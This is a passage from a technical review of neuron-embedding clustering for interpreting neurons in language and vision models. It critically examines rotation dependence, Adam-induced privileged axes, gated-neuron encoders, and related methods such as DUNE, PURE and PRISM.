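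A rotation makes the dependence on axes explicit. Take a neuron with weights (1, 1) and two inputs, p = (2, 0) and q = (0, 2), and then rotate all three vectors clockwise by 45° (calculated here):

| | Original axes | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Input p | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Input q | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Weighted sums for p and q | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
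| Embedding of p | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Embedding of q | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Distance between embeddings | 1 | 0 |

Both activations are unchanged, but the neuron now has one feature cluster where it had two.

A transformer's predictions barely depend on how its residual stream is rotated, so two models with the same behaviour could give different feature clusters for the same neuron. For any single neuron, some rotation puts w along one axis. Every input that activates the neuron then has an embedding along that axis, so the neuron looks perfectly monosemantic.

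Suppose the axes were completely arbitrary, like a random rotation. One can work out what neuron embeddings would then measure on average (calculated here). The average of Σ wᵢ²pᵢqᵢ over all rotations in d dimensions is

(|w|²(p · q) + 2(w · p)(w · q)) / (d + 2)

Unlike the ordinary dot product p · q, this counts the part of each input along w three times and everything else once. If a fraction f of every input's squared length lies along w, the distance between two neuron embeddings is roughly the distance between the raw vectors divided by 1 + 2f. With f = 0.1, every distance shrinks by about a sixth.

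Dividing all distances by the same number does not change which examples are closest to each other. A single random set of axes in 768 dimensions would typically deviate from the average by only about 0.06. So if the axes were arbitrary, multiplying by the weights would add almost nothing to a comparison of the raw vectors, and any real advantage of neuron embeddings in a residual stream must therefore come from meaningful axes.

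This is less of a problem where the coordinates are themselves neurons. In a plain multilayer network, each layer reads directly from the neurons of the layer before. A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's activations also reads directly from neurons, as in Foote's small experiment on handwritten digits. In both cases, the axes form a privileged basis, and each entry of e is the contribution of one earlier neuron.

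Those earlier neurons may be polysemantic too. If two features reach the neuron through the same earlier neuron, their embeddings will be similar. If one feature reaches it through different earlier neurons in different examples, those examples may end up in separate clusters.

### Evidence on the residual stream's axes

Training may still make the residual stream's axes special, as the unusually large coordinates in trained transformers suggest. In a 2023 study, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values at some point in a test batch. To measure the effect without choosing a cutoff, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

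If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The actual coordinates had much heavier tails. When the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

To find the cause, they replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike, but the heavy tails remained. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which is evidence against the idea that the model relies on the axes to limit rounding errors. In the variant they trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again once the model rotated them back for use inside the layers.

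The special axes are therefore the ones in which the layers store their weights. Neuron embeddings use these axes, so if any coordinates of the stream are meaningful, the method uses the right ones.

This left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the learning rate, Adam's first step has size 1 in each coordinate, giving (1, 1). If the gradient is first rotated 45° clockwise, it becomes (2.83, −1.41), and the step is (1, −1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0) instead of (1, 1) (calculated here). Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step either way, because its step is proportional to the gradient.

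*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrated this inside attention heads. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key weights only through their product, so both can be rotated without changing what the head does. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies were indistinguishable when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and their query–key products differed by 56% by the end of training.

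These rotations act within a head, not on the residual stream, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test it in the stream. Singh also proves that Muon, a newer optimiser, preserves this rotational symmetry. If that also holds in the stream, models trained mainly with Muon may have less distinctive axes, and neuron embeddings could be less useful for them.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this more directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with two optimisers. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the model's residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

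*From Attention to Activation* (2024) also provides strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in models of this kind. Its OrthoAdam optimizer, a variant that computes Adam's averages in a rotated basis, nearly eliminates the extreme activations.

However, outliers don't show that the axes carry meaning. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that researchers had described the special axes only as statistical anomalies, without identifying a functional role for them. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders line up with the outlier axes, but give no details.

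Outliers could make neuron embeddings worse. In an extreme case, two inputs might both have the value 20 in the same two coordinates, while their other 766 coordinates are unrelated and have a typical size of 1. If the neuron's weights are all of similar size, the two large coordinates make up about half of each embedding's squared length. The distance between the embeddings is then about 0.49 (calculated here), just below the threshold, so the method would merge two inputs with almost nothing in common. Small weights on the outlier coordinates would prevent this and give neuron embeddings an advantage over the raw vectors, where the outliers keep their full size.

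Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, claim that individual coordinates carry meaning. They replaced every coordinate of a model's final hidden state with its sign, plus or minus 1. The four language models they tested kept 56% to 94% of their top-five accuracy at predicting the next token. Shuffling the signs across coordinates reduced their accuracy to zero.

Almost any choice of axes should give this result. If a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original (calculated here). The signs therefore keep most of the vector's direction, and shuffling them destroys it.

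In other experiments, Nalagatla and colleagues tested 175 concepts. The best single coordinate separated a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary with an average score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is no separation. In untrained models, the score was only 0.60 to 0.68. Training clearly matters, but showing that the axes matter would require comparing them with randomly rotated coordinates of the same trained model. Flipping the signs of a concept's coordinates had an effect only when more than about 200 to 500 were flipped, so the information the model uses is spread over hundreds of axes.

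de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made the comparison with rotated coordinates. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another model, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. They repeated this after rotating the second model's coordinates, the ones they searched for a match, by increasing amounts. Such a rotation leaves all distances between sentences unchanged. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

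The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 is small, but the original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. When de Varda and colleagues compared the models with recordings of human brain activity during reading, rotation reduced the correlation by about 17% in one data set (from 0.065 to 0.054) and 27% in another (from 0.071 to 0.052).

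An axis can recur across models without representing anything a person would recognise, so the researchers also compared coordinates with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words. These features also matched the original axes better than rotated ones. But the best rotation the researchers could find matched them much better than the original axes did, and they conclude that the axes are "partially canonical".

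This gives neuron embeddings some support, because the axes of the stream are better than random ones. But the advantage is modest, since most of the correlation remained after a random rotation. The study also concerns how well single coordinates match outside targets, and a method could sort a neuron's inputs well or badly for other reasons. The study gives no reason to trust a boundary between two feature clusters just because the model computed the products behind it. One could check a particular neuron by rotating h and w together at random, repeating the clustering and seeing which groups persist.

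### Gated neurons and effective encoders

Foote states that one can compute neuron embeddings for any MLP neuron, whatever the rest of the architecture. The definition assumes that a neuron has one vector of input weights, as in GPT-2, but many recent language models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, use gated MLP layers. In these, each neuron has two input vectors, w_up and w_gate. With u = w_up · h and g = w_gate · h, the activation is

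a = σ(g) × u

where σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, either GELU or its close relative SiLU. The factor σ(g) acts as a gate that determines how much of u passes through. Since u can be negative, the neuron can have large activations of either sign.

The embedding needs both w_up and w_gate. If w_up = (1, 0) and w_gate = (0, 1), then h ⊙ w_up keeps only the first coordinate of h, so it omits the input that opened the gate. Similarly, h ⊙ w_gate keeps only the second coordinate and omits the input that passed through.

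Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that a strongly active gated neuron nevertheless responds mainly to a single direction. When g is large, σ(g) is approximately g and its slope is approximately 1, so the activation is close to the product g × u. Its gradient is then

gradient ≈ u × w_gate + g × w_up

Most neurons activate strongly almost only when g is positive. If u is also positive and similar in size to g, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate. If u is negative and similar in size, the gradient points along w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders and treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

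The identity for multiplication by squares explains why a sum and a difference appear (calculated here):

g × u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

u + g is the dot product of h with w_up + w_gate, and u − g is its dot product with w_up − w_gate. The activation is therefore strongly positive when h extends far along the first effective encoder and little along the second, and strongly negative when the reverse is true. The squares alone could also give a strong positive activation when u and g are both negative, but σ suppresses it.

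Shabalin and Piotrowski add that the two effective encoders, the sum and difference of w_up and w_gate, are roughly at right angles. The encoders' dot product is |w_up|² − |w_gate|² (calculated here), so they are at right angles when w_up and w_gate have the same length, whatever the angle between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead attribute this to w_up and w_gate being roughly at right angles, which is not quite the reason.

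They used effective encoders to match neurons with transcoder features, but the vectors can also be used in Foote's formula. One would first divide a neuron's dataset examples by the sign of the activation, then compute h ⊙ (w_up + w_gate) for the positive examples and h ⊙ (w_up − w_gate) for the negative ones. Without this split, the clustering would mix inputs with opposite effects on the residual stream.

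The approximation depends on u and g being similar in size. With the vectors above, the inputs (6, 6) and (12, 3) both give an activation of about 36. The positive effective encoder is (1, 1), so their embeddings are (6, 6) and (12, 3), and the distance between them is 0.14. Gradient times input gives approximately (36, 36) for both, so the distance is 0 (calculated here). The gap between the two distances would grow for inputs where u and g differ more.

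As a check, Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from three layers of the model Gemma 3 4B. At high activations, the average direction roughly matched the prediction. But the average does not show how often single inputs deviate from it, and the derivation does not cover weak activations.

Elsewhere, they use the exact gradient at each input as the neuron's effective encoder. Multiplying this gradient by h would give an embedding for a gated neuron without any assumption about the sizes of u and g. For a ReLU neuron, this embedding reduces to Foote's definition. Both versions for gated neurons still use the coordinates of the residual stream, so they change under rotation as the original embedding does.

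## Experiments with neuron embeddings

Foote published two experiments with neuron embeddings in a 2024 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the first, Foote clustered the dataset examples of GPT-2-small's neurons. In the second, Foote added a penalty based on the embeddings when training a sparse autoencoder for a small digit classifier.

One motive was that dataset examples can make a unit look simpler than it is. Researchers at Google had found a case of this in the language model BERT and called it an interpretability illusion.

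### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers in BERT's final hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They call each number a neuron, but the numbers are coordinates of the model's running vector, like those of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

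Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear meaning within each of the three collections of text, but the meanings were unrelated. Among the Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values asked what a particular song meant. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported a historical event. In the novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

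To see how common this was, two people looked at each of 87 sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets with the highest values on a coordinate, 82% of the sets with the highest values along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across the four collections, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

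Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Second, sentences close together in the space tend to have similar content. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction itself means nothing. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

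Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers counted how often a word became steadily more or less common along a coordinate. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. The researchers advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

Foote describes the illusion a little differently, as one in which the strongest examples suggest a simple explanation and weaker ones reveal further behaviours. Both descriptions can apply at once. In BERT, the ranges of the ten highest values overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of collections, so merging the collections would often put examples from just one of them at the top of the list and the patterns from the others further down. Clustering makes a long list quicker to read, which would help a reader find those patterns, but it can't reveal a pattern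 from a kind of text that the researcher never collected.

### Feature clusters in GPT-2-small

Foote ran GPT-2-small on 10,000 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The threshold for dataset examples was 75% of each neuron's highest activation in Neuroscope, an online catalogue that covers a much larger body of text. When more than 100 passages passed this threshold for a neuron, Foote kept the first 100 found instead of the 100 strongest, to capture behaviours that appear below the highest activations. The process took a few hours on one GPU.

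One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, each showing a distinct behaviour. The clusters grouped passages that expressed the same idea in different words. Two of them concerned numbers of events and were close together in the tree of merges. According to Foote, neurons with several related behaviours are common in GPT-2-small. They may be connected with feature splitting, in which one unit of a small sparse autoencoder covers several related features and a larger autoencoder gives each its own unit. Foote suggests that clustering the examples for each unit of a small autoencoder could identify the units likely to split.

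For the layer-7 neuron, passages with the same activating token merged first, and these small groups then joined into the six clusters. This fits Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that a shared word produces more overlap in neuron activations than a shared meaning. The residual stream still contains the activating token's starting vector, so some of the similarity between two passages may come from the word itself.

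A second neuron had one common behaviour and one rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1, or about 98 passages to 2 in a sample of 100. If a behaviour accounts for 2% of the passages above the threshold, someone who reads 20 of them has a 33% chance of seeing it. A sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including it, and clustering then separates it from the rest. If the behaviour accounts for only 0.5% of the passages, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including it (calculated here). Clustering reduces the amount of reading, but it can only find behaviours that appear in the sample.

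The 75% threshold is a more serious limitation. The experiment covered only the top quarter of the activation range, although Foote argues that the method makes it feasible to summarise examples from the whole range. In the pentagon model of superposition, two features activate the horizontal neuron at 31% of the strength of its main feature, so neither would reach the sample on its own. If a neuron's maximum activation is an outlier, very few of the 10,000 passages may reach the threshold.

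Foote also built a public website for browsing each neuron's clusters. It links each cluster to similar ones in other neurons, which Foote found by comparing the embeddings of the clusters' central examples. These links are useful because a feature in superposition is spread over many neurons, but Foote does not test whether the linked clusters work together. Foote acknowledges that ignoring features that emerge only from several neurons at once is a significant limitation.

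### The comparison with raw vectors

To find out whether multiplying by the input weights helps, Foote also clustered the vectors that the MLP layer receives, without the weights. These are typical distances over all neurons in GPT-2-small:

| What Foote clustered | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors h | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embeddings h ⊙ w | 0.21 | 0.73 |

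Neuron embeddings gave tighter clusters that lay further apart, which Foote attributes to the weights selecting what matters to the neuron.

Part of this pattern comes from the merging threshold, which puts average distances below 0.5 within clusters and above 0.5 between them for any input vectors. Only the difference between the two rows is informative, and it also depends on how many clusters each version produced, because small clusters tend to be tighter. Foote does not report these counts.

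Distances within clusters were about a third smaller with multiplication by the weights than without it, while distances between clusters were about a sixth larger. If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, the multiplication would shrink all distances by about the same factor, so this result is some evidence that the axes are informative. The evidence is weak because each version formed its own clusters, so the rows do not compare the same pairs of examples.

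A larger problem is that each row uses its own measure of distance, and a measure can separate the examples cleanly but divide them wrongly. If the distance between two passages were 0 when they have the same activating token and 1 otherwise, the clusters would have a distance of 0 within and 1 between, which beats both rows of the table. Yet this measure would split "large" from "big" and put both senses of "bank" together.

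Foote reports that clusters from neuron embeddings had fewer errors, especially with a simpler and faster clustering algorithm, but calls this anecdotal. A proper test would need a judgement that doesn't depend on the distances used for clustering. People could sort a sample of passages without seeing the clusters, or the clusters could be checked against text with labelled word senses.

Multiplying h by the weights of a different neuron would be a useful control and would take little compute. If the clusters were just as tight, the gain would be due to the general geometry of the residual stream, for instance because most neurons have small weights on its unusually large coordinates.

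The other control is to replace the neuron's weights with a random vector, collect the passages with the highest dot product with it, and cluster those. The work on BERT suggests that these clusters would look meaningful, since people found patterns for random directions as often as for single coordinates. If so, a readable feature cluster in GPT-2-small would be weak evidence that the neuron detects that feature. It might only show that similar passages lie close together in the residual stream.

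### Scoring polysemanticity by distance

If the embeddings of a neuron's examples form one dense group, the neuron is presumably monosemantic. Foote proposes scoring neurons on this, which would be much quicker than reading examples. The candidate scores are the largest distance between two embeddings, the mean distance between embeddings, the number of clusters, and the mean distances within and between clusters.

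These scores can conflict. The table below gives three of them, calculated here for invented neurons with 100 examples each. The distance is 0 between examples in the same tight group and 1 between examples in different groups.

| The neuron's examples | Mean distance | Largest distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tight groups of 50 | 0.51 | 1 | 2 |
| Tight groups of 98 and 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 2 |
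| Tight group of 99 and one stray example | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| One loose group, every pair 0.3 apart | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

The mean distance barely reflects the rare behaviour in the second row, so by that score the neuron looks far more monosemantic than the one in the last row, which has only one loose group. The rare behaviour does affect the largest distance and the number of clusters, but a single odd example affects them in the same way. None of the scores is reliable alone, and all of them depend on the choice of axes because the embedding does.

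Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They use CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, to represent the 50 image patches that activate a channel most strongly, and sort the patches into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three numbers: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the class labels of the images, and how clearly each cluster fits one text description better than the next best. A channel scores high only if all three are high. Channels in the classifier's last group of layers scored higher than those in the group before it.

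Gupta and Kumar also compare each number with the value expected by chance, while Foote's scores have no such comparison. Their estimate of chance doesn't work for the separation of clusters. They rotate all the vectors at random and cluster again, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The rotated vectors therefore form the same clusters as the originals, apart from variation in the clustering algorithm, so the comparison can't show whether the clusters reflect real structure. The comparison with class labels is sounder because they shuffle the cluster assignments, which destroys any real match.

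### A sparse autoencoder trained on the distances

In the second experiment, Foote used the distances during training to push each unit of a sparse autoencoder towards a single feature. The usual sparsity term only makes units fire rarely and does not directly penalise them for responding to different things.

The autoencoder reads the activations h of an MLP layer's neurons, and unit j has encoder weights wⱼ. For each unit, the training procedure keeps a running average h̄ⱼ of the inputs that activated it. When a new input h activates the unit, the procedure computes two embeddings with the unit's current weights and adds their distance to the loss:

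penalty for unit j = 1 − cos(h̄ⱼ ⊙ wⱼ, h ⊙ wⱼ)

Foote sums the penalties over all active units and all inputs in the batch, multiplies the sum by a constant λ₂ and adds it to the autoencoder's usual loss, whose sparsity term has the constant λ₁. Foote stores the average of h, and not of the embeddings, because the weights change during training and old embeddings would go out of date. The average is then updated by the rule

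new h̄ⱼ = 0.9 × old h̄ⱼ + 0.1 × h

The last ten activating inputs make up 65% of the average, and the last 22 make up 90% (calculated here), though Foote describes it as what the unit has responded to throughout training. A unit that responded to one feature for a while and then to another would be penalized mainly around the switch.

Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1, 0), its running average is (2, 0, 1), and the new input is (0, 2, 1). The embeddings are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which are at right angles, so the penalty is 1. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the second weight until the unit no longer responds to the new input. The unit then specialises, which is the intended effect.

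Once the weights are (1, 0, 0), however, the unit reads from only one neuron. All its embeddings point along the same axis, so the penalty is zero for every input that activates it. If the neuron is polysemantic, the unit is equally polysemantic, but the penalty is still zero. The extra term therefore favors units that copy single neurons, even though a sparse autoencoder is supposed to improve on single neurons. Foote's results do not show whether this happened. One could check by measuring how concentrated each unit's weights are on a few neurons.

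Foote tested the term on a small network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, which classified the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with 94.0% accuracy. Foote trained two autoencoders with 512 units each for one pass through the training data, one with the term and one without. Foote added the term after 200 steps, about 40% of the way through training, so that the units could settle first.

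| Measure | Standard autoencoder | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Total activity | 2,600 | 3,300 |
| Share of units active per input | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Loss of digit accuracy (percentage points) | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Largest distance between a unit's examples | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Mean distance between a unit's examples | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Test images that activate a unit | 7 | 32 |
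| Units that never fire on the training data | 23.8% | 3.7% |

The accuracy figures come from running the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations. The two distances are medians over the units, with each unit measured on up to 100 test images.

The extra term made the autoencoder worse on the usual criteria. Reconstruction was less accurate even though many more units were active, which normally makes reconstruction easier. About 12 of the 512 units were active per input in the standard version and about 47 with the extra term (calculated here). The classifier's layer has only 64 neurons, so explaining an input with 47 units is not much simpler than explaining it with the neurons.

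The distances fell by about 40% and 60%. The drop in the largest distance is notable because the units had more examples, which tends to increase that distance. But training minimised almost exactly these distances, so the fall shows that the optimisation worked and doesn't establish that the units became more monosemantic. Foote says only tentatively that they seemed easier to interpret, and invites readers to compare the two autoencoders on a website.

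Foote suspects that units came to represent broader features, which respond to more images but to the same thing in each. One such unit responds to lines or curves along the middle of the image, particularly towards its left and right edges. Its examples were on average only 0.01 apart. The unit makes the classifier more likely to answer 9, and also 6 and 4, and to a lesser extent 7 and 8. It could be detecting one visual feature that several digits share, or a mixture of features. MNIST has a label for every image, so Foote could have measured how units respond to different digits, although a shared stroke is a valid feature that no digit label describes.

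The most surprising result is the decrease in dead units, which never fire. They are a serious problem in large autoencoders because they waste capacity. The penalty applies only to active units, so Foote could not explain the decrease, but speculated that the term forces the autoencoder to use more of its units. A simpler possibility is that the second autoencoder was less sparse. A fair comparison would use a standard autoencoder with λ₁ low enough that it also has 9.1% of its units active. Without it, one can't tell how much of the change in dead units, or in the distances, is due to the new term. Foote gives no repeated runs, error bars or values for λ₁ and λ₂, and notes that it is unclear whether the results would carry over to larger models.

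Text with labelled categories, such as parts of speech or news topics, allows a more independent test. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) applied one to autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each unit, they compared the distributions of its activations in different categories, with a score of 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On parts of speech, the coordinates of the model's hidden state averaged 0.34, the units of a smaller autoencoder averaged 0.54, and those of a larger one averaged 0.60. The order was the same on the other four datasets.

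This score is also flawed, because a unit that always fires weakly for nouns and strongly for verbs would get a high score although it responds to both. Any unit that fires for a single category automatically gets a 1, which probably favours autoencoder units because they fire rarely. But the labels are unrelated to how the autoencoders were trained, so the comparison avoids the circularity of Foote's.

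### Later work on the same product

A limited search found no replication of Foote's experiments and no application of the method to a larger model. *NeuronScope* (2026) clusters the text segments that activate a neuron in a Llama model, but it uses embeddings of the segments and leaves out the neuron's weights.

The closest thing to a large-scale test is *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which arrives at the same product without citing Foote and also uses it to cluster a unit's strongest activations. Its units are the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which read from the layer's hidden neurons, so each entry of the product is one neuron's contribution. The architecture does single out these neurons' axes, so good results for DUNE do not show that the residual-stream coordinates Foote used in GPT-2-small would work as well.

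The samples are also far larger. For DINOv2, an image model, Bağcı and colleagues used the 400,000 strongest activations per unit, and processing one layer took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU. They used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups, determines the number of groups from the data and can leave ambiguous points unassigned.

They then go further than Foote and split the unit into one subunit per cluster. If a hidden neuron contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, its whole weight goes to that cluster's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally. For example, if a unit has weights (2, 2, 1), and one cluster depends on the first neuron and another on the second, the subunits have weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). These add up to the original weights, so the sum of the subunits always equals the original activation and the model's behaviour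 does not change.

Bağcı and colleagues evaluated the subunits in several ways that do not use the clustering distance. One test predicted a unit's activation on new images from a single text concept. The average correlation between prediction and activation was 0.10 for the original coordinates of DINOv2, 0.34 for the subunits, and 0.13 for subunits made by dividing the weights into random groups. The clusters therefore contain information about what activates a unit, and having more units does not by itself explain the gain. Three vision-language models, shown the top images of units from different methods, also preferred DUNE's subunits to the original coordinates.

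They also built units by clustering the model's raw activations. These units scored higher than DUNE on coherence, 80 against 65, but that score favors them because it measures similarity in the same space in which the activations were clustered. On the prediction from text concepts, the units did worse than DUNE, with a correlation of 0.26 against 0.34. The two methods differ in more than the vectors they cluster, so the comparison isn't a clean test of whether the weights help.

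Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether subunits could be used to change a model's output. In an image-captioning model, they set to zero the subunits that most supported the presence of a given object. At the best setting, this removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects. The same procedure on the original coordinates removed the object from 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. The best product of the two rates across all the settings they tried was 0.39 for DUNE, 0.23 for the original coordinates and 0.32 for the best sparse autoencoder.

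The results on language models were weaker. The researchers split the output coordinates of one MLP layer in Gemma 3 270M and compared the subunits with autoencoders and transcoders that had a similar number of units:

| Test | Original coordinates | DUNE subunits | Best autoencoder or transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a written description predict when the unit is active? | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
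| Can a judge spot the passage that does not belong? | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Can a text encoder tell active from inactive passages? | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| Does a description predict how strongly the unit fires? | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

In the second test, a language model has to find the one passage in five that doesn't activate the unit, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. By this test, the subunits were hardly more coherent than the coordinates they came from. Results for another layer and for the model Qwen3 0.6B were also mixed.

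The scores rose sharply when the researchers counted a unit as active only above a certain share of its maximum. With a cutoff of 25%, the subunits scored 85.5 on the first test, higher than every other method at the same cutoff. With a cutoff of 75%, they scored 38.3 on the second test, though one autoencoder reached 42.6. The subunits are much easier to interpret when they fire strongly than when they fire weakly, as expected, since the clusters came from each unit's strongest activations. Foote's clusters in GPT-2-small are based on activations above 75% of the maximum, and nobody has checked whether they also describe the same neurons' weaker activations.

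## Other ways of grouping what activates a neuron

Foote's method compares inputs by what one neuron responds to in them. Other researchers also start from the inputs that strongly activate a unit, but compare them differently. Some use the activity of the neuron's whole layer, or the contributions of the layer below. Others run the inputs through a separate model, or group them by how strongly the unit fires. The choice matters because a clustering algorithm finds groups under almost any measure of distance, whether or not the neuron processes those groups differently.

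### Comparing inputs by the network's own activity

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compared images by the activity of a whole layer. They chose a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3, which has 2,048 channels, and treated each channel as a neuron. They averaged every channel over all positions in an image, so that one vector of 2,048 numbers described the image. Their procedure for one neuron has four steps:

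1. Take the 100 images with the highest activation and compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of their vectors.
2. Merge the closest groups one step at a time, up to a chosen distance threshold, and count the groups that remain.
3. Divide the images again into that number of groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a fixed number of centres, k, among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. Remove outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
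4. Average the vectors in each group and scale the result to length one.

The result, called a concept vector, is a direction in the layer's activation space, so the method starts from a single neuron and ends with a population-level description.

One neuron responded to apples, sports scenes and, in three images, net-like patterns. The net group was too small to keep, so the neuron has two concept vectors. Only 52 of the 100 images that activate the neuron most remained after the clean-up, so the two concepts leave out nearly half of them.

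O'Mahony and colleagues then showed eight people the images that extended furthest along the concept vectors of eight neurons. The participants always picked out the image that did not belong, and they agreed with a proposed label in 97% of cases (31 out of 32, calculated here). The test was small and did not include random directions as a control. Such a control matters because annotators in the BERT study found patterns for random directions about as often as for single coordinates.

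The images in a group were also much more similar to their concept vector than to the neuron's own direction. This would be true of almost any group, because a concept vector is an average of such images, while the neuron's direction is zero in 2,047 of its 2,048 entries.

A layer's activity reflects everything in an image, including things that the neuron ignores. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the images that activate it also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activity of other neurons in the layer. The layer's activity therefore differs a lot between these images, although the neuron responds to the same thing in each.

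Dreyer and colleagues instead describe each image by how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron k:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the layer below, and the second factor is the gradient with respect to Aᵢ. Their product is gradient times input, so for a ReLU neuron that takes its input directly from the layer below, it is the same product as Foote's embedding, with earlier neurons as the coordinates.

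They then run k-means on these vectors for the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly. Each cluster centre defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the one whose centre is nearest. In the image classifier ResNet-50, this separated orcas from printed letters on one neuron, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard on another.

The methods were compared by cropping every image to the part that mattered to the neuron and representing the crops with CLIP. A good method should produce groups whose crops lie close together in CLIP's space and far from the crops of other groups. Grouping by attributions did better than grouping by layer activations in all three ResNets tested, with two, three, four or five groups per neuron. It did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2.

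The comparison between attributions and activations is fair because both came from the same full images, and it suggests that filtering out what doesn't affect the neuron helps. The DINOv2 result is harder to interpret. Its groups scored best even though the model has no access to the ResNet's weights, so the score depends more on visual similarity than on agreement with the neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues give an example where CLIP and attributions group images differently. A ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the neuron appears to detect the same shape in both. Attributions can also go wrong. When many of a neuron's images showed a single class, such as lacewings, those images were so similar that k-means put them in one group and all the remaining images in the other.

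### Comparing inputs with an outside model

An outside model can also supply the vectors used for grouping. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) does this for language models. The method runs a model over web text in 512-token passages, averages a neuron's activation over each passage, and samples 1,000 passages from the top 1%. A separate text encoder turns each passage into a vector, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 passages with the highest activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description.

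To score a description, Kopf and colleagues ask Gemini to write ten new texts that contain the described concept. They measure the neuron's average activation on each of these texts and on each of 1,000 random passages. The score, called AUC, is the share of pairs of a new text and a random passage in which the new text activates the neuron more. A useless description should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

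The table gives the average scores for about 60 units per model. The last column gives the score of a single description per unit, produced by one earlier automatic method for GPT-2 XL and by another for the other models.

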